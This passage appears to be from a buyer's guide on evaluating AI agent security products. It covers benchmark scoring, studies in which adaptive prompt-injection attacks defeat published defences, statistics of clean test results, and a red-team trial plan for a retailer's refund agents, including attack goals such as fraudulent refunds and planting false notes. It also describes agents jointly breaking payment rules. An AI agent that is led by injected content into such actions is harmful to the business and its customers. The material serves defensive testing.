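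A benchmark score combines several results into one number, and the formula may not match the buyer's priorities. *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), from the testing company SecureIQLab, gives a product 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a log, and 25% for only logging it. Before any weighting, a product that blocks every attack but logs none would score 75%, and so would one that blocks and logs three quarters of attacks and misses the rest completely. The retailer would much prefer the first product in front of its payment system.

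The *AgentShield Benchmark*, an open test with 537 cases, subtracts points for false alarms. The penalty is 40 times the false alarm rate raised to the power 1.3. A product that blocks half of all legitimate requests loses about 16 points. One with a 1% false alarm rate loses only a tenth of a point, even though that rate produces 10,000 false alerts a day in the example above.

Customer satisfaction is even weaker evidence, because customers can't report attacks they never noticed. They can judge whether a product is easy to install and whether the vendor responds to support requests. Even those judgments are unreliable when they come from only a few customers, and Zenity's platform had five stars from a single rating on Gartner's *AI Application Security* page.

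### Attackers who adapt

Most published tests use a fixed set of attacks. A developer can adjust a product until it catches all of them, perhaps by recognising their wording rather than what makes them harmful. Real attackers change attacks that fail, so a score from a fixed set tends to overstate protection.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. The study also included a competition with over 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted.

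That was close to a worst case, since the researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. Later work used attackers with fewer resources. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. Its automated attacker didn't know which defence it faced, could make only a small number of attempts, and learned only whether each attempt had worked.

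| What the researchers tested | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two defences based on how the prompt is written (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| PIGuard, a filter for injected text, on GPT-4o-mini (*AutoDojo*) | 0% | 28.0% |
| Average across defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model (*Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*) | 21.7% | 41.8% |

The last row comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). On another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The rows aren't comparable because the attackers had different resources. The models in the last two rows are also weak by late-2026 standards, so the success rates may be lower on current models. The fixed test understated the risk each time, which is the result that matters to a buyer.

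Five of the defences in *AutoDojo* stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but only one of them, Progent, still did so against the adapting attacker. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and doesn't have to recognise malicious text. Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the agent. "Resolve this complaint" is therefore a riskier instruction than "refund order 4417 if the parcel is lost", whichever product the company buys.

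Restricting agents can also make them less useful. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) turned three existing tests of agents' usefulness, including one for customer-service agents, into security tests. They tested several defences, including CaMeL, which separates planning from reading. None consistently combined strong security with strong usefulness against attackers who adapted. This is the most recent of these studies, and its tasks are more realistic than most.

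Nearly all these defences come from research papers. A commercial product may combine several of them and receive weekly updates, so the failure rates don't directly apply to it. But a vendor that reports only results from a fixed test gives buyers no reason to expect lower failure rates.

### What a clean test proves

The limit of about 3/n on an agent's error rate after n clean tests also applies to a security product's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%.

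| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A slightly more cautious two-sided interval gives about 16% for 20 trials. Measuring rare events requires a much larger sample than most demonstrations allow. To show that a false alarm rate is below 0.01%, the retailer would need about 30,000 legitimate calls with no false alarms.

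These limits assume independent trials. Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models, according to a passage Willison quotes. The attacks were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 counted as independent for one model, its failure rate would be at most about 0.4%. But runs of the same scenario resemble one another, and if the test amounts to only 72 independent trials, the limit is about 4%.

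The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that a researcher named Rehberger published in August against the same product running one of the same models. The attack worked in three of five runs, and variants worked in three and four of five. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, since three successes are compatible with anything from about 15% to 95%, but they are enough to show that the clean result over 72 scenarios didn't cover an attacker who had studied the product.

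A product can also pass a test because the attackers were weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence that its developers tried to test with an automated attacker that adapts. The attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and couldn't improve. The developers didn't count this in the defence's favour, noting that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness." A company can guard against this mistake by first checking that the same attackers can break the unprotected system.

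### Few independent comparisons exist

CISOs may not yet be able to rely on independent tests of agent security products. In early 2026, NSS Labs, which tests security products, announced a programme for AI guardrails and firewalls. It said these products "have not yet been independently validated through standardized testing." Two such programmes started in 2026, but neither appears to have published a product comparison by early December.

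| | SecureIQLab | NSS Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 18 under consideration | Not announced |
| Tests | 24 attack scenarios and 8 for false alarms | Hundreds of thousands of attack variations, including misuse of tools |
| Settings | The vendor's recommended defaults | Tests matched to each product's documented features |
| Money | SecureIQLab's own; vendors can buy marketing rights to the results | Keysight, a test-equipment maker, is lead partner |
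| Status | Results due on 20 July 2026 | Method published in April 2026 |

AMTSO, the standards body for security product testing, lists the SecureIQLab comparison with that July date. Testing default settings is sensible, since many customers never change them. But eight false-alarm scenarios are too few to measure a rate as low as 0.01%. The plan also excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP, which are among the products that matter most to a company with connected agents. SecureIQLab may list a product as "Tested, not published", for example when it decides that publication wouldn't serve the public interest.

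F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an NSS Labs white paper on testing guardrails (Knowles, 2026, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*). All three sell guardrails, so buyers should know about their support, but it doesn't make the method unfair, and a tester needs vendors' help to set products up properly.

Most published results involve a vendor with an interest in the outcome. F5 had SecureIQLab test F5's guardrails with 19,679 attack cases, a large sample that covers only one product. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* compares DKnownAI Guard with products from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera, using human labels as the correct answers. DKnownAI Guard came first, with a detection rate of 96.5%. It also correctly passed 90.4% of harmless inputs, the best result of the four, but flagged the other 9.6%. At that rate, a million harmless calls a day would produce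 about 96,000 false alerts. Ordinary traffic may well cause fewer false alerts than a test set that includes difficult cases, but a buyer would have to check.

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory of 17 products, listed its lab tests as "pending" for products from Akamai, Amazon, Microsoft, Cloudflare and F5 on 20 November. For now, CISOs who want comparable numbers will probably have to run their own tests.

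### A trial on the refund workflow

The trial should compare the product with the best the retailer can do without it, so the retailer tightens its permissions first. It adds the one-refund and delivery-status checks to the payment server and the two-field form for the delivery supplier. Otherwise, the product would get credit for stopping attacks that a small change to the payment server would also stop.

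The retailer then builds a test copy of the workflow with invented customers, no real money and a stand-in for the delivery supplier's agent. It needs the software supplier's written permission to include the support agent. The trial runs as follows:

1. The retailer replays 30,000 recorded calls from ordinary days through the product, which only raises alerts at this stage. Staff check every alert, because the recording could contain a real attack. If 1,000 messages a day lead to five calls each, six days of traffic are enough.
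2. The test copy handles 300 ordinary refund cases with the product and the same 300 without it. A recording can't show whether an agent finishes its task after the product blocks one of its calls.
3. An outside team spends five days attacking the version without the product and five days attacking the version with it. The team may know which product it faces, see the results of its attempts and change its approach.
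4. Staff run cases in which agents break a rule together without any attacker. In one, the support agent arranges a refund while marketing's agent sends a goodwill payment for the same parcel. In another, "probably lost" becomes "lost" on its way to the billing agent.
5. Somebody switches the product off in the middle of a working day, to see whether payments stop as planned.

The recordings contain customers' personal data, so the retailer should run the replay on its own systems if the product allows it. Otherwise, the retailer needs a data-processing contract with the vendor and should remove names and addresses before sharing the recordings. Removing them might slightly change the false alarm rate.

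The test team needs to define a successful attack. Wang and colleagues offer a useful definition based on what the writer of a text has the authority to decide. A customer may report that a parcel never came, so a false report is fraud, not prompt injection. But the customer has no authority to decide whether the delivery supplier has confirmed the loss, so if a screenshot gets the agents to accept that it has, the attack has succeeded. Without such a rule, the vendor and the test team could disagree about whether the product should have caught an ordinary lie.

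The retailer should give the team about eight specific goals, such as getting a refund for a parcel that was delivered, obtaining another customer's address, or planting a false note that survives until the next complaint. It should count the goals reached, not the share of attempts that succeed, because an adapting team's attempts aren't independent and the first hundred may be practice. The team will have learned something by the time it faces the product, which makes the comparison slightly harsh on the product, but a real attacker would learn too.

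For the cases in step 4, the retailer can record separately whether a rule was broken, whether a later step stopped the harm and whether the task was finished, as Ma and colleagues do in EAIR. A product that prevents double payments by blocking half the refunds would then not look successful.

The CISO, the finance department and the head of customer service should agree the pass marks before the trial, and show them to the vendor. The vendor gets one chance to configure the product, and then nobody changes the settings. These marks are only examples:

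| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Attack goals | At most half as many as without the product, and no new ones |
| False alarms | At most 3 in 30,000 recorded calls |
| Ordinary refunds | At most 3 fewer completed out of 300 |
| Added delay | Under 2 seconds for 95% of refunds |
| Rules broken by agents together | None in 100 runs of each case |
| Outage | Payments stop within a minute; delivery questions continue |

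The "no new ones" condition covers the possibility that attackers get in through the product itself. If the tightened workflow passes without the product, the retailer doesn't need to buy it. A small improvement could be due to chance, for example if a rule breaks in 30 of 100 runs without the product and 20 of 100 with it.

### Are such trials too slow?

Vendors can fairly object that a trial like this leaves the retailer's agents without the product for a couple of months, and that the results are soon outdated. By the time the retailer signs, the vendor may have updated its filters several times, the software supplier may have changed the support agent's model, and attackers will have new ideas. Benchmarks age quickly too. Wang and colleagues note that Terminal-Bench, a test of agents' usefulness, went from version 2.0 to 3.0 in July 2026 and to 4.0 in August.

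The objection is strongest for the detection rate, which a single update can change. But it applies equally to the vendor's own evidence, because a benchmark score from the spring is as out of date as a trial run at the same time. The retailer also doesn't have to leave its agents unprotected for two months, since it tightens their permissions before the trial starts.

The test copy, recorded traffic, interaction cases and pass marks can also be reused for the next product or the next version of this one. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest rerunning a fixed set of cases whenever the rules change, and listing which actions the software newly allows, refuses or sends to a person. The retailer could do this overnight after each update. Reruns catch updates that break something but can't reveal new kinds of attack, so the outside team should return once or twice a year, and after any major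 change of model or owner.

Established vendors already accept outside tests of their conventional products, which also change constantly. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined a programme run by SE Labs.

A smaller trial is justified in some cases. A tool that only lists agents can't block a refund, so a few weeks of use and a check against known agents would be enough, while a gateway that every payment passes through warrants the full two months. A small company that can't afford an outside team could still replay its own traffic, which costs little and measures false alarms, something no vendor can do for it.
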